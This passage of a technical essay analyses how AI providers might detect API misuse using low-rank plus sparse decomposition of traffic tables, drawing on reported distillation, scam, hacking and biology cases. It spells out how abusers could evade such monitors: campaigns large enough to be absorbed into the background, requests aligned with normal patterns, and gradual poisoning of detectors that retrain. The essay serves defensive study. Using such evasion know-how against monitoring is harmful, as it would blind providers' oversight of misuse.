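Some changes are temporary but predictable. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A background learned from the previous eight weeks would not contain this spike. A full year of data would include one, but it would also mix traffic from old and new models. Nixon and colleagues found that the median output on their platform fell from a few hundred tokens to below one hundred within a year, and that the dominant models changed. A provider would do better to learn the background from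 recent weeks and keep a separate calendar of known events.

### How to measure it

A provider could test whether its ordinary traffic is low-rank in a few days, using its own logs and no labelled attacks. Outsiders have less data, but they could start with the trace that Nixon and colleagues released. It contains no text, but it identifies the user and model for each request, which is enough to build tables of accounts by models and hours by models.

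To study topics, outsiders would need public chat logs. WildChat has about a million conversations over 13 months and includes user identifiers, so outsiders could use it to build a table of accounts by category. LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar in size but has no user identifiers, so they could use it only to study embeddings and overall volumes. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five chatbots, though most of its conversations are with ChatGPT. All three datasets contain chats, not API traffic. Chat logs also vary in content. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), the share of conversations that involved information retrieval ranged from 33.5% to 57.8% between datasets.

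The analysis should begin with the singular values. In many tables they fall roughly as a power law, so that the i-th is proportional to 1/i^α. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), which studied tables of model outputs, points out that α = 1/2 is a dividing line. Above it, a fixed number of patterns is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the table. Below it, high accuracy requires a number that grows in proportion to the table. For 500 columns, the share of the squared total that 20 patterns capture depends on α as follows:

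| α | Share captured by 20 patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 18% |

The provider should compare the result with that of a shuffled table, made by randomly reordering the entries within each column. Shuffling preserves how common each category is and how much its use varies, but removes the links between categories. If the real table's singular values fall no faster than the shuffled table's, the accounts share no patterns worth subtracting. The provider should repeat the comparison with each account's counts divided by its total, so that a few large customers don't dominate the result.

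Patterns that fit one set of weeks well may not fit the next. To check this, the provider can learn 20 patterns from four weeks of traffic and test them on the fifth. It can hide a tenth of each account's categories, estimate the account's mixture of patterns from the others, and predict the hidden entries. This is a better test than projecting complete rows onto the patterns, which is too easy because the projection uses the entries it is supposed to explain. If the predictions are no better than each category's average, the patterns are of no use to a detector.

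The last check is whether the subspace stays the same from month to month. Let P and Q hold the 20 patterns from two different months as orthonormal columns. Their overlap is the sum of the squared entries of PᵀQ, divided by 20. It is 1 if the two subspaces are the same and averages 0.04 for random subspaces in 500 dimensions. The overlap between two random halves of the accounts from a single month gives a realistic upper limit, since even they won't agree perfectly. An overlap between months far below this limit means the background is drifting.

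The provider can use the same data to test whether the accounts form a union of subspaces. It would group accounts with similar profiles, learn two or three patterns within each group, and again predict hidden entries in a later week. If these predictions are much more accurate than those from 20 patterns shared by all accounts, ordinary use is simple within each group but the table as a whole is not low-rank, and a single split into L and S is the wrong model.

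## Is misuse sparse?

In the running example, misuse could change 5,000 of the table's five million entries, or only 0.1%. Those entries could be one odd category in each of 5,000 accounts, or all 500 categories in ten accounts. If the table had a row for each hour instead, they could be ten hours in which every category surges. All three patterns are sparse, but the first affects few entries in each account, the second few accounts, and the third few hours.

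PCP's main recovery theorem assumes that the corrupted entries are scattered at random. In *Robust Subspace Learning*, Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues (2017) consider whole-row outliers a better model of malicious users, such as people who enter false ratings throughout a recommendation system. Outlier pursuit uses that model. Misuse can also be sparse across accounts but not over time. If someone misuses one stolen account out of 10,000 every hour for a month, a table organized by hour contains no clean hour from that month.

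What PCP does depends on both the number of affected entries and their arrangement, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues emphasise. Suppose 500 accounts each make the same extra requests in the same ten categories. Together they change 5,000 entries, and these changes form a table of rank 1.

### Traces of three documented operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes some operations in enough detail to guess how they would look in a traffic matrix. The traces suggested here are inferred from those descriptions, not measured.

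In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The month-long campaign used stolen API keys, and the hacktivist's software rotated requests among them, so the attack traffic blended in with the owners' own traffic. Each owner's account would probably have kept its ordinary profile and gained a few unusual entries, for example in exploit development or network scanning. Ten keys and five such categories would give 50 unusual entries, the kind of deviation PCP is meant to find. These entries would stand out less if an owner was a security firm, or if the rotation left only a handful of requests on each key.

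The scam in the report, by contrast, was not sparse in time. A China-based app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the supposed members were Claude personas. Over two weeks in April, the personas produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day, in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio also used many throwaway organizations, so the scam may not have been sparse in accounts either.

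Nearly all of the scam's requests would fall under role-play or companionship, as they would for an honest companion app. If honest apps use only that one category, PCP at the default lambda puts their traffic in S together with the scam's. If they use a broad mix of categories that many accounts share, their traffic and the scam's may both end up in L. In either case, PCP doesn't separate the scam from the honest apps.

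In the influence operation, a French advertising agency used one account to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In the traffic matrix, the account would be a single row with high counts in news writing and translation. PCP might flag it if few other customers combined those categories in the same way, but it might also flag a real news agency.

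In another influence operation in the report, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to generate fake news with a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. If each kind of request has its own category, this operation affects only 87 entries, three per account, but the 29 rows are all multiples of the same pattern.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so we can't tell from them what share of all misuse is sparse. They also include only operations that someone noticed.

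### Distillation: many accounts, one pattern

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each.

Individual prompts could look like those of a legitimate customer. One example from Anthropic asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with transparent reasoning. Such campaigns stood out because variations of a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also sent synchronized traffic with identical patterns, which Anthropic thinks may have been a way to balance the load and avoid detection.

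Traffic like this is closer to low-rank than to sparse. Suppose every account in the campaign divides its requests among categories in the same proportions, p, and account i sends cᵢ requests in total. The campaign then adds cᵢ × pⱼ to the entry for account i and category j. These additions form a table of rank 1, and adding more accounts increases the number of non-zero entries without raising the rank.

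One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests, which makes each account look more ordinary. But if the unrelated requests follow patterns already in L, each row is an ordinary mixture plus a multiple of p, so the campaign still adds at most one to the rank. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which Anthropic says made its campaign harder to detect as a coordinated operation. If the account types had different profiles, it would take several patterns to describe that campaign.

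The campaigns in Anthropic's September report were not sparse in time either:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

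Xiaomi spread its requests over more than 1,500 accounts, so the average account sent about 13 a day. A per-account volume limit would hardly have affected Xiaomi. Alibaba's accounts were much busier. On the peak day, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges, or roughly 860 each.

### When PCP treats a campaign as background

For a simple campaign, it is possible to calculate exactly where PCP will put it. Suppose that each of *a* accounts makes v extra requests in each of *b* categories, and that every other entry in the table is zero. The campaign is then a uniform block of a × b cells. PCP puts the whole block in S if

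a × b < 1/λ²

and in L if a × b is greater than 1/λ².

This generalises the earlier limit for new workflows, which came from comparing the penalty for keeping the block in L, v√(ab), with the penalty for moving it to S, λvab.

The optimality conditions used earlier rule out a split that divides the block between L and S, although this comparison alone does not. They require a table Y equal to UV\* + W, where the largest singular value of W is below 1. Each entry of Y must have magnitude lambda and the same sign as the matching entry of S wherever S is not zero, and magnitude below lambda elsewhere.

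- **Small block.** Let S be the block and L be zero, so that UV\* is also zero. Choose a Y with lambda in every cell of the block and zeros elsewhere. The entries meet the conditions. Y is also W here, and its largest singular value is λ√(ab), which is below 1 when ab is below 1/λ².
- **Large block.** Let L be the block and S be zero. UV\* then has 1/√(ab) in every cell of the block and zeros elsewhere. Choose Y = UV\* and W = 0. All that remains is to check that the entries are smaller than lambda, and 1/√(ab) is smaller than lambda when ab is above 1/λ².

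The optimum is unique in both cases, because one of the two parts is zero and no non-zero table H can meet the conditions for a tie. When ab equals 1/λ², the way the block is divided does not change the value PCP minimizes.

In the running example, the default lambda is 0.01 and the limit is 10,000 cells. A campaign with 500 accounts and 10 categories has 5,000 cells and goes to S, where an investigator could find it. With 2,000 accounts it has 20,000 cells and goes to L, leaving nothing in S.

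The amount v cancels out, so a campaign with 2,000 accounts could make ten times as many requests without becoming more visible in S.

The limit depends heavily on lambda. Paffenroth and colleagues got their best results on network data with a value about 14 times the theoretical one. The same increase here would give a lambda of 0.14 and reduce the limit to 51 cells:

| Categories in the campaign | Largest campaign in S, lambda 0.01 | Largest campaign in S, lambda 0.14 |
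|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 accounts | 51 accounts |
| 10 | 1,000 accounts | 5 accounts |
| 50 | 200 accounts | 1 account |
| 500 | 20 accounts | none |

If its block were isolated, the 87-entry fake-news operation in Bangladesh would go to S at the default lambda and to L at the higher one. Raising lambda to avoid false alarms can therefore hide even small coordinated campaigns.

Whether PCP separates out a campaign also depends on the provider's size. At the default lambda, 1/λ² equals the number of accounts, provided there are more accounts than categories. PCP therefore puts an isolated campaign in L when the campaign's share of all accounts, multiplied by its number of categories, is greater than 1. In a table with a million accounts, a network of 20,000 would make up 2%. PCP would put its requests in S if they were concentrated in ten categories, and in L only if they were spread over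 more than 50. So PCP would not necessarily miss the distillation campaigns just because they are large.

The same calculation shows that outlier pursuit, which penalises whole rows, treats an isolated group of identical accounts as outliers if the group has fewer than 1/λ² accounts, however many categories are involved. With the λ that Xu and colleagues prescribe for up to 37 outliers, the limit is about 200 accounts. This is higher than PCP's limit for a campaign that affects all 500 categories, but lower than its limit for one that affects only ten.

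### Overlap, gaps and noise

Real campaigns are not isolated blocks, and the rest of the table can move the limit in either direction.

Overlap with ordinary use can greatly reduce how much of an account's activity appears in S. In an otherwise empty table, an account with identical counts in all 500 categories goes to S. But if every other account has the same flat profile, as in the earlier example of the large firm, the account can make about 23 times as many requests as each of the others before any of its requests appear in S. A campaign whose requests resemble those of a popular product can therefore end up in L at any size, even if nobody planned it that way.

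Standardising the columns, as in the running example, has a smaller effect. Accounts outside the campaign then have slightly negative values in its categories instead of zeros. If the campaign uses ten otherwise unused categories, PCP puts all of it in L once it reaches 910 accounts, instead of just above 1,000. PCP splits a smaller campaign between L and S. With 500 accounts, each campaign entry has a standardised value of 4.36, of which 3.36 goes to S and 1 to L.

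Gaps in the block have the opposite effect. *Finding Dense Clusters via "Low Rank + Sparse" Decomposition* (Oymak and Hassibi, 2011) studies networks in which members of a group are linked to one another more often than to outsiders. In a table of who is linked to whom, a fully connected group is a square block of ones. If links exist with probability p inside the group and q elsewhere, the group must have more than 1/(λ(p − q)) members under the paper's condition. When p = 1 and q = 0, this is the same limit as above. If p − q is only 0.5, the group needs twice as many members, so its block has four times as many cells.

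The version of their method closest to PCP also needs more than half of the links inside the group to exist. Otherwise, in large networks, the complete block is almost certainly not the optimal L. A similar effect seems likely in API traffic. If each campaign account uses only four of the ten target categories in a given week, and the four vary by account, most entries in the block are zero, and PCP may leave much of the campaign in S.

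Random variation also blurs the limit. *Breaking the Small Cluster Barrier of Graph Clustering* (Ailon, Chen and Xu, 2013) proves that a similar method, applied to random networks, recovers all groups above one size and ignores all groups below a smaller size. The ratio between the two sizes grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of members in the network, and the theorem does not cover networks with groups in between. For noisy API traffic, the 10,000-cell limit is therefore best treated as approximate.

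### Looking for campaigns in the low-rank part

A provider can also check L for components that were not there the week before, because a campaign large enough for PCP to absorb into L may add one.

This could reveal campaigns whose individual entries look normal. Suppose the provider subtracts the known patterns and is left with independent noise of standard deviation σ. In a table with 10,000 rows and 500 columns, the largest singular value of such noise is about 122σ. If 2,000 accounts each add one σ in each of the same ten categories, the largest singular value rises to about 175σ, which is a clear signal even though few of the 20,000 affected entries would stand out individually.

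To find new components, the provider needs a record of the old ones, which it could keep with a subspace tracking method like those described earlier. Such a method needs an initial estimate, which Vaswani and colleagues say can come from running PCP on an early stretch of data. But a campaign already active during that stretch may become part of the background. Alibaba's campaign lasted for months, so a background learned from eight weeks of traffic in May and June would probably have included it.

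The provider also needs a measure of change that is sensitive to a single new pattern. The average overlap suggested earlier for comparing months is not sensitive enough, because the overlap only falls from 1 to 0.95 if a completely new pattern replaces one of 20. Vaswani and colleagues instead use the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces, which rises from 0 to 1 in this example. However, this measure also rises sharply when a weak ordinary pattern is poorly estimated, so the provider would have to learn how much it normally varies from week to week.

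Tracking methods assume slow change, so a campaign that starts overnight may be easier to notice. One that grows gradually is more likely to become part of the updated background.

A new component's two singular vectors show which accounts and categories contribute most to it. This gives an investigator somewhere to start, but the component may not have a single cause. If two new patterns have similar singular values, noise can mix them so that each component contains some of both. The provider may also have to search separately for smaller campaigns, which PCP leaves in S as thousands of individual entries.

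A provider could find smaller campaigns with the "peeling" strategy of Ailon and colleagues, which recovers the largest groups, removes their members and runs the method again on what remains. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 accounts fit known patterns and the provider sets them aside. The remaining table has 1,000 rows, so its default lambda is about 0.032 and its limit is 1,000 cells. A campaign with 150 accounts and ten categories would then appear in L as a single pattern. But Ailon and colleagues assume that each member belongs to only one group, while an API account can mix several kinds of use. The provider might also set aside accounts in which a campaign has mixed its requests with ordinary ones.

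### Campaigns and product launches

A product launch can create the same block. If 2,000 legitimate customers adopt a feature that generates requests in ten categories, the numbers in the table may be identical to those from 2,000 fraudulent accounts, and no method could distinguish the two cases from the table alone. The provider would have to investigate every new component, and legitimate changes may well be more common than campaigns.

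Misuse and legitimate traffic can also shift at the same time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In a table with a column for each model, this shift would appear in the same column as the legitimate rush to try the new release. Ignoring new components after a launch would reduce false alarms, but it could also miss distillation when distillation is especially attractive.

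Most launches bring in established customers with unrelated payment details, whereas DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. Clustering accounts by such details could help test whether the accounts behind a new component are linked.

Traffic after a ban may also help distinguish misuse from a legitimate feature. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. In the traffic matrix, the same pattern of categories would probably have continued in new accounts. There is no obvious reason why a legitimate feature would produce this shift. But the provider can only see this sign after it has identified and banned some of the accounts.

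### When only the content is harmful

Some misuse leaves no deviation in the counts. If two accounts have identical rows in the data and PCP has a unique solution, their rows in L and S are also identical, because swapping the accounts does not change the data. A laboratory developing a vaccine and one making a virus more dangerous would get the same result if they asked for the same amounts of literature review, data analysis and editing.

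Anthropic's biology cases show that this problem is realistic. Over several weeks, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about avian influenza. The plan involved introducing mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne transmission. Claude helped with study design, data analysis and writing, all of which are common in legitimate biology. Anthropic concluded that the work concerned a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, but this judgement depended on the content of the messages and who sent them.

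Misuse can also be a tiny share of an account's traffic. In another case, a customer spent about an hour using Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The request came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together sent tens of thousands of messages within days. Even if the grant application had an unusual profile, it would have been a small part of that account's row, so PCP might have flagged the account for being a reseller but not for the virus research.

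Influence operations can be just as hard to detect. One account in the Central African Republic produced daily material for a radio station as part of a Russian state-aligned operation. Anthropic found that most of the text looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. It first identified the network after a tip from outside investigators.

Reading the text does not always reveal misuse either. In the dating scam, the system prompt resembled that of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the victims believed they were talking to humans. The evidence of deception was in how the studio advertised and operated its apps.

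More detailed categories would help in some cases. A provider could separate influenza research from other biology, or create a category for work on transmissibility. But choosing such a category requires someone to anticipate the harm, which is what the provider hoped to avoid by using an anomaly detector. These categories also rely on users to describe their work accurately. In one of Anthropic's toxin cases, a researcher obscured the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins in progress reports and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague.

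## What changes when abusers adapt

An abuser can adapt by describing the work vaguely, as the toxin researcher did, or by changing how many requests each account sends, in which categories and when. The recovery theorem of Candès and colleagues covers changes in the size of matrix entries but not a deliberate choice of their positions.

The difference comes from the certificate used to prove the theorem, which depends on the positions and signs of the deviations but not on their sizes. The theorem guarantees that a certificate exists for nearly all arrangements of a given number of deviations. When deviations land at random, the exceptions are too rare to matter, but an abuser can look for them. One exception is the earlier case of a stolen account used only for an ordinary mixture of requests, which can't be detected from the table. The guarantee from Hsu and colleagues covers deviations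 in chosen positions, but only if there are far fewer of them.

### Which anomalies leave a residual

Lakhina and colleagues give a condition for detecting an anomaly when the normal subspace is fixed. They write an unusual observation as

y = y\* + fθ,

where y\* is what the observation would have been without the anomaly, θ is the anomaly's direction (a vector of length 1), and f is its size. Let ρ be the length of the part of θ that lies outside the normal subspace. If ρ is zero, the anomaly leaves no residual, however large it is. Otherwise, a detector that raises an alarm when the residual is longer than δ is certain to detect the anomaly if

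f > 2δ/ρ.

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which y\* already has a residual of length δ pointing in the direction opposite to the anomaly's. The anomaly must then cancel that residual before it can produce one in its own direction.

Suppose a table has two categories, coding and web search, and ordinary accounts make four coding requests for every three searches. The normal subspace is the line through (0.8, 0.6). With δ = 5, the condition gives these sizes:

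| Direction of the extra requests (coding, search) | ρ | Size at which detection is certain |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 16.7 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 35.7 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | none |

If an account with 40 coding requests and 30 searches adds 20 searches, its residual rises from zero to 16 and sets off the alarm. If it instead adds 16 coding requests and 12 searches, the change has the same Euclidean length of 20, but the residual stays at zero.

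Lakhina and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an anomaly would align perfectly with the normal subspace. That is reasonable for accidents, because with 20 patterns and 500 categories, a random direction has a ρ of about 0.98, so nearly all of the anomaly remains visible. But abusers don't choose their direction at random, and anomalies in some directions leave little residual even without any planning. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, measured how much the residual grew for each unit of traffic added to each of 144 flows on the Abilene network. It grew by at least one unit for 99% of them, partly because a flow adds traffic to every link it crosses, but it consistently grew little for two flows that connected Chicago and Los Angeles.

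A provider can run the same check on its own detector to learn which categories to monitor by other means. For extra requests in a single category, ρ is √(1 − s), where s is that category's share in the incoherence condition. If 20 patterns are spread evenly over 500 categories, s is 0.04 and ρ is 0.98. If one pattern consists almost entirely of a single category, s might be 0.96, which makes ρ 0.2 and the size at which detection is certain about five times as large.

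### Contaminating the training data

A detector that keeps learning from live traffic also learns from the traffic its opponents send. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this on the PCA detector from Lakhina and colleagues. In the test, an attacker who plans to flood part of a network first sends extra traffic there during the training period. PCA finds directions with high variance, so the extra traffic turns the normal subspace towards the future attack.

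Nelson, a co-author, reports that the detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks after training on the original traffic. An attacker who could see only the traffic at its own entry point raised the miss rate to 28% by contaminating the training data enough to increase the average volume on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew all traffic on the network, including future traffic, raised it to 38%. The 3.67% baseline is favourable to PCA because Nelson chose the two weeks of data on which it performed best.

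Removing flagged traffic before retraining didn't solve the problem, because contamination small enough to pass one week's detector enters the next week's training data, and the new detector lets slightly more through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a way to amplify a weak attack over many rounds of retraining. In simulations, contamination that grew quickly caused many missed attacks within a few weeks, while slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice. The simulations used artificial traffic with stable patterns because the real traffic changed too much, and PCA often performed poorly on it from one week to the next even without an attacker.

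The proposed defence replaces PCA with PCA-GRID, an older robust estimator, and sets the alarm threshold from medians, which a minority of extreme values barely affects. At any level of contamination, the new detector missed about half as many attacks as PCA. With 10% contamination it would miss roughly 14% of attacks, still nearly four times PCA's rate on the original traffic. Its trade-off between detections and false alarms stayed close to ideal at that level, whereas PCA was close to random guessing at 20%. On uncontaminated data, the new detector was slightly worse than PCA. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the same work, reports that it also kept a significantly lower false-positive rate under contamination.

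These results may overstate the protection. The best-informed attacker optimised its contamination against PCA rather than PCA-GRID, and a new defence usually looks better against attacks designed for the old one. A cruder attack, which shifted about half of the observations by a constant amount, was as effective against PCA-GRID as against PCA, though its effect was comparatively small. Nelson considers such shifts difficult for any subspace method. The experiment did not test PCP.

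### Large spikes and small shifts

Huang and colleagues distinguish an opponent who can change a few data points without limit from one who can change every point slightly. PCP is much better suited to the first, provided the altered entries are scattered.

The four-by-four table of ones shows why. With lambda at 0.5, PCP exactly recovers the ones whether the corner is 10 or 1,000 too high, and the same certificate proves both cases. Each entry of the certificate is at most lambda in size, which puts a fixed limit on how much any single entry of the table can influence the background. In PCA, that influence grows with the size of the error.

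Now suppose an opponent adds 1 to each of the eight entries in the top two rows. The rows become 2, 2, 1 and 1 times the same pattern, so the table still has rank 1. Leaving everything in L gives an objective of 6.3, while moving the additions to S gives 8, so PCP leaves S empty. The block threshold for coordinated campaigns comes from the same effect at a larger scale.

Abusers can also change their traffic gradually. A change that is small compared with normal weekly variation can end up in stable PCP's noise term or in L, the low-rank background. If it ends up in L and the provider uses that L as the reference for the following week, the next change is measured against a background that already includes the first.

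### How far can an opponent move the background?

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) examines what changes when attackers adapt to a much simpler detector. The detector keeps the average of its training data and flags any new point more than a fixed radius away. Unflagged points enter the training data and move the average. The analysis assumes the attacker knows the detector and its data exactly.

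If the detector keeps all its data, n initial points and i hostile ones can move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Each new point counts for less as the history grows. If the detector keeps only a fixed number n of points, the displacement can reach i/n. For n = 10,000, the opponent needs at least this many points:

| Displacement, in radii | Full history | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,183 | 10,000 |
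| 2 | 63,891 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 190,855 | 30,000 |

A full history is safer, but it adapts badly to legitimate change, which is the reason for retraining in the first place.

Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, the average's expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. The attacker's points push the average outwards by a fixed amount, while legitimate points pull it back harder the further it has moved, until the two effects balance. The limit is 0.053 radii at a share of 5% and 0.25 radii at 20%.

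Kloft and Laskov checked this on recorded web requests with 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an opponent would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the training traffic, depending on the attack. They also simulated an attack that they had calculated would require 15.2%. Contamination failed when the opponent controlled 14% of the training traffic and succeeded at 16%.

The percentages do not carry over to PCA or PCP, and the proof assumes that legitimate traffic stays the same on average. But the opponent's share of the training data probably matters for any detector that retrains on live traffic. Finer models of ordinary use may be more accurate but also easier to contaminate. If the provider learns a separate background for each type of customer, as a union of subspaces would suggest, an opponent with few accounts can still supply a large share of the data for one type. For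 example, five fraudulent accounts make up 10% of a group of 50.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to learn the background from a trusted reference period or from customers whose identity and business the provider has checked. An abuser who arrives later can't influence that background. However, the background soon goes out of date, and verified customers may not represent everyone else. The provider also can't be sure that the reference period was free of misuse.

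Capping each account's influence on training limits the opponent's share of the data. If every account has the same weight, an opponent with 100 of 10,000 accounts controls 1% of the weighted data, regardless of how many requests it sends. Caps also reduce the weight of large legitimate customers, so those with unusual habits may produce more alarms. An opponent can still gain influence by opening more accounts, so it would be better to apply the caps to verified organisations than to individual accounts.

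Slower retraining gives each new observation less weight, and holding data back for a while gives investigators time to remove misuse before the detector learns from it. But both also mean that early adopters of a new feature are treated as suspicious for longer. Kloft and Laskov also suggest suspending updates when the false alarm rate exceeds a set limit, because a background that has moved towards an attack fits legitimate traffic less well. With a limit of 0.5% and an opponent who controls 5% of the data, they bound the displacement at 0.058 radii. However, a product launch can also raise false alarms, and this rule would then stop the background from updating when it needs to.

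Comparing the current background with older ones can reveal slow drift. Suppose the normal subspace turns by 3 degrees a week in a constant direction. The sine of the angle between consecutive weeks' subspaces is 0.05, but over twelve weeks it reaches 0.59. Legitimate change accumulates in the same way, so a large angle is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove contamination.

A provider can also run several matrix designs at once, because an account with an ordinary mix of categories may still stand out in its choice of models or its hours of activity. However, more designs produce more false alarms. If three designs each flag 1% of 10,000 legitimate accounts independently, together they flag about 297 accounts, while one design would flag 100. Counting only accounts flagged by at least two designs reduces this to about three, but misses misuse that is visible in only one.

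Some signals are harder to manipulate than others. Huang and colleagues give the example of email, where senders control the text but not the information mail servers add on the way. API customers choose their prompts and timing, but they need a working payment method and may have to prove their identity. These checks make additional accounts more expensive. They also burden legitimate customers, require the provider to hold more personal data, and do little against stolen API keys, which are tied to the real owner's identity.

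Secrecy is a weak substitute for these measures. Huang and colleagues recommend assuming that an opponent knows the algorithm, though it may be realistic to keep the data private. An API customer normally can't see other customers' traffic, which makes the background harder to estimate. Still, in Nelson's experiment, the opponent with only a local view did considerable damage.

### What imitation costs the abuser

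An abuser who imitates ordinary use has to send extra requests or work more slowly. In the example with two categories, an account that needs 30 searches must make 40 coding requests to match the ordinary ratio, so more than half of its requests are cover. Spreading the work over time avoids some of these cover requests but delays the result.

Limiting what each account can do without being detected could seriously hinder misuse that depends on volume. Alibaba's distillation campaign averaged about 11.5 million exchanges a week. If monitoring had held each account to 100 exchanges a week, the campaign would have needed about 115,000 accounts, compared with about 3,500 active on its peak day. A detector can therefore be useful even if it never catches a careful abuser. Kloft and Laskov similarly argue that contamination would be prohibitively expensive if it required supplying 5% or more of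 a very busy site's traffic.

However, cover traffic can also bring in revenue. The proxy network that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests may have been paid for both. Some distillation prompts already look ordinary, so they need little cover. Volume matters even less when a few responses are enough to cause harm. The customer who drafted a grant application for orthopoxvirus research needed only about an hour, so a limit on weekly volume would not have prevented it.

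## From a deviation to a justified alert

The grant application for orthopoxvirus research hardly affected its account's counts. Conversely, harmless activity can produce a large residual whenever a customer does something new.

A firm that moves its software from another provider brings its full volume of requests in a single week. A shop that retranslates its catalogue once a quarter has an ordinary row for twelve weeks and a spike in the thirteenth. A political scientist might have a model label 200,000 speeches in one month and then never use that category again. New customers often begin with test requests that are a poor guide to their later use. A team that tests models for safety may send prompts that look like abuse even to someone who reads them.

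Rare languages are a problem because standardising gives their few users large values. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 accounts in the running example translate into Faroese, in equal amounts, and the others never do. Each of the ten gets a standardised value of √(9,990/10), or about 31.6. The number of requests cancels out, so five requests a week produce the same value as 5,000. Unless the rest of the accounts' activity predicts this use, PCP leaves nearly all of that value in S, where it is more than three times the suspicious 9 in the earlier example.

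A residual measures how rare an activity is among the provider's customers, but harm depends on what someone does with the answers. A flag is evidence of misuse only if abusers deviate more often than other customers do, and even then most flagged accounts can be innocent.

### The base rate

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and its detector flags 90 of those 100. The precision, meaning the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, depends on the false alarm rate:

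| False alarm rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Abusive accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, an abusive account is 90 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one. But the odds of abuse start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag only raises them to about 1 to 111. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing the alerts in the first row would take 63 people a 40-hour week, and reviewing those in the second row would take about seven. The 21% false alarm rate from the Norwegian network would produce 210,000 false alerts.

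Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks, using the example of a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions lowered that share to 58%, so the detection rate mattered much less than the false alarm rate. The anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Studies of industrial plants also suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false.

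Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the base-rate argument to users and proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal. For example, the provider could act only on customers flagged two weeks in a row. If the weeks were independent, a 1% false alarm rate would fall to 0.01% and detection to 81%, for a precision of about 45%. But a customer with an unusual business looks unusual every week. If half of the false alarms come from such customers, about 5,000 of them remain after the second week and precision is only 1.6%.

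The calculation also treats the 100 abusive accounts separately. If they belong to five campaigns of 20 accounts each, finding one account in a campaign may lead investigators to the rest through shared payment details. The provider could then use a stricter threshold. At a detection rate of 20% per account, the chance of catching at least one of 20 is 99% if the detections are independent. However, accounts that behave alike tend to evade a detector together, so the real chance could be much lower.

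### Turning S into a ranking

S has 500 entries for each account, and investigators need one list. The provider can score an account by its largest entry, by the sum of its entries' absolute values, or by the row norm, which is the row's length as outlier pursuit measures it. These three scores can put different accounts first:

| Deviations in the account's row | Largest entry | Row sum | Row norm |
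|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in one category | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 in each of nine categories | 4 | 36 | 12 |
| 0.8 in each of 100 categories | 0.8 | 80 | 8 |

The largest entry favours misuse with a single purpose, such as an account that suddenly writes only phishing emails. It is also the score most exposed to the rare-language problem. The row norm favours moderate deviations in several categories. A stolen key might produce this pattern if its new user scans networks, writes exploits and drafts ransom notes.

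The row sum favours activity spread thinly over many categories. It can find an account that someone has taken over completely, but it also ranks resellers highly. It is also sensitive to noise. If ordinary variation leaves 0.1 in every category, the row sum is 50 but the row norm is only 2.2.

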